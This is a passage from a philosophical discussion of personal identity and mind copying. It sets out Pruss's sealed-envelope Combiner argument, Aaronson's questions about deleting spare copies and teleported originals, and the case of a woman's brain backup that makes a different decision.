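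*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) formalizes the physical view. It proves that two copies are distinct bearers of experience, if they bear any, even when they hold identical information. But the proof relies on a definition that identifies each bearer by its physical line of descent, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

By contrast, *What counts as death* claims that a new self constantly replaces the old one. On this view, a person's relation to themselves a minute from now is a weaker form of their relation to themselves ten years from now. If ordinary life already works this way, being copied need not count as dying.

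### The machine with the sealed envelope

In *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, Pruss (2006) uses the details of how copying works to argue against psychological continuity as an account of personal identity. He imagines a machine, the Combiner, that reads two people's brains, *a* and *b*, as strings of bits, destroying them as it goes, and writes one new brain, *c*. The machine copies each bit on which the two brains agree, and opens a sealed envelope wherever they differ. It uses the bit from *a* if the envelope contains an X and the bit from *b* if it contains a Y.

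If the envelope contains an X, the new brain always ends up as a copy of *a*, so a psychological theory implies that the first person survives. If it contains a Y, the theory implies that the second does. If the two brains happen to be exactly alike, the machine never opens the envelope and does the same thing whichever letter is inside. Pruss considers it absurd that, on the psychological theory, the letter still determines who survives.

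A defender could say that the two people have merged, so neither survives. Pruss replies that with an X in the envelope, changing *b* would never have changed the result, so *b* was not copied. And if one bit of *b* had been different, the first person would have survived. In a real brain, one random event at a synapse could make that difference without changing anything in the new brain.

The defender could instead say that both people survive, because what matters is that someone has the right memories, whether or not that person is identical to the original. Pruss answers that if nothing connects him to the person who resembles him, the resemblance is a coincidence. If he faced execution, he would not be comforted to learn that a perfect double on another planet would live, though he might be glad that someone would carry out some of his plans.

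He adds a more practical case in which a computer stores scans of two identical people and, to save space, keeps one file and a note that there should be two. If someone later builds two people from the file, there seems to be no answer to which is which.

The objection is serious for any theory that requires a single survivor and identifies that survivor by how the information was copied. It is weaker against Wiley's view, in which two identical brains are instances of one person and there is no further question about which instance survived. Views based on the body can easily answer that brain *c* is a new brain and both people are dead. Pruss says he is not entirely convinced by his own arguments, and he exempts theories that require memories to stay within a single brain.

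### Deleting a copy

Aaronson imagines that you made spare copies of yourself before a dangerous climb and came home safely, so the copies are now an expensive nuisance. He asks what you should do with them, since deleting them might be murder, suicide or neither.

How serious it is to delete a copy depends largely on whether the copy has ever run. A stored snapshot has no experiences, so deleting it ends none, but it does remove a possible life and the original's backup in case of an accident. If the original is alive, this seems more like a loss of property than a killing. Deletion is much more serious if the original is dead, because the snapshot may then be the only way to continue that person's life, at least according to psychological theories of personal identity.

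A running copy is different. If it were deterministic and exactly in step with the original, deleting it would end no experience according to Unification, and one of two experiences according to Duplication. If chance is involved, the copy soon has thoughts that nobody else has. It can also want to go on living, and the original's survival may comfort it no more than the double on another planet would comfort Pruss. A reader commenting on *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity* says that both copies are fully the same person as before, but that killing one is murder as soon as a single neuron has fired after the copying.

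Aaronson raises the same issue about travel to Mars by radio, asking whether someone should painlessly shoot the original if the machine leaves it on Earth. Someone who believes in branching identity might agree to this beforehand because one branch will live. But the person who faces the gun is the other branch, and would lose the rest of that branch's life. This is a reason to destroy the original before it wakes, if at all, though bodily theories count that as a death too.

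### Whether a backup preserves a life

Suppose a woman backs up her brain on Monday. On Tuesday, after hesitating for weeks, she decides to leave her job, and on Wednesday she dies. Her family starts the backup, which also hesitates but decides to stay. If the decision was so evenly balanced that chance settled it, the backup may be a perfect statistical copy of her as she was on Monday. She might have decided to stay herself, so the backup's different choice is not an error.

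The backup cannot restore the run. It has no memory of Tuesday, and the decision she actually made has no further effect on its life. Someone who thinks character and memory are what matter would see this as similar to losing two days to amnesia, with almost everything preserved. Someone who identifies a person with a particular run or body would say that she died on Wednesday, and that the backup would not be her even if it had made the same choice.

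In principle, the family could recover the woman as she was on Wednesday by replaying every chance event and outside influence since Monday, and she would remember leaving her job. Nobody today could record all those events in a human brain. Even with such a record, her family would know only that they had someone exactly like her, with her decisions intact, and would still have to decide whether that was enough.
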